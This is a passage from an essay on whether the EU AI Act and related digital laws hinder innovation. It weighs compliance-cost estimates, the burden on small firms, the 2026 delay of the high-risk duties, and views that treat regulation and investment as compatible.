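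Critics also worry about the number of rules. Suarez Puga discusses the AI Act together with other European digital laws, including the Digital Markets Act, which puts special duties on dominant platforms. There is some evidence that such laws delay products. Apple kept Apple Intelligence off iPhones in the EU until spring 2025 and blamed the Digital Markets Act. However, that law applies only to the largest platforms and aims to help smaller companies compete, so a small Galician company could gain from it.

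Europe uses less AI than the United States. Alameda Castillo (2026), in *Innovación y protección en la difícil senda regulatoria de la IA*, reports that Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU's economy commissioner, acknowledged the gap in autumn 2026 and said the EU did not want to fall behind. But the AI Act is a poor explanation for most of the gap, because the gap is older than the Act and the high-risk duties still do not apply. Companies may have held back because they expected the rules, but this effect is hard to separate from that of the lack of capital and skills, which Alonso Betanzos described before the law existed.

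For the same reason, nobody can yet measure what the high-risk duties cost in practice. The best-known figures are forecasts from 2021. The Commission's impact assessment for the original proposal estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and that checking compliance would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these are 5% to 9% of the system's value. A study for the Commission estimated that setting up a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000.

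The critics' best argument about small companies comes from the second estimate. A large company can spread the cost over many products, but for a firm with a turnover of €2 million, even the lower figure is almost a tenth of a year's sales. The burden also depends on the industry. The company in the antenatal example already needs a quality management system under medical device law, so the Act would add much less. A start-up that sells recruitment software may have to build one from scratch.

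Supporters of regulation reply that Europe does not have to choose between regulation and innovation. In *Sobre la falsa elección entre la regulación y la innovación*, a lecture to a summer school in Zaragoza, Casanovas (2025) calls the choice false and looks for ways to regulate through the responsible use of AI in research and education. The digital lawyer Maitane Valdecantos told Pascual (2026), in *Regular la IA no es frenar la innovación*, that regulating AI does not mean slowing innovation.

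They are right that the two can go together. A hospital may be more willing to buy the antenatal monitor if somebody independent has checked it. But this does not show that every duty in the AI Act is worth the burden it imposes. The EU accepted part of the complaint when it postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026. But de la Serna (2026) points out in *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general* that the delay also postpones protection against AI tools used in employment and migration.

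A third view is that the way Europe spends its money is more to blame. Invertia's *Europa quiere aplicar la inteligencia artificial no solo regularla* (2025) criticises the excess of local initiatives, disconnected programmes and funds lost in bureaucracy. It calls for larger cross-border projects, but not for Europe to abandon protection.

Alonso Betanzos's 2021 article is closest to this third view. She too wanted coordinated investment and less red tape, and she expected regulation to help. She would probably agree with Casanovas that this is a false choice, since she treated regulation and investment as parts of the same plan. But the proposal she endorsed did not yet cover general-purpose models, and in the statements cited here she does not say whether the final duties are too expensive for small companies or whether the EU was right to delay them.
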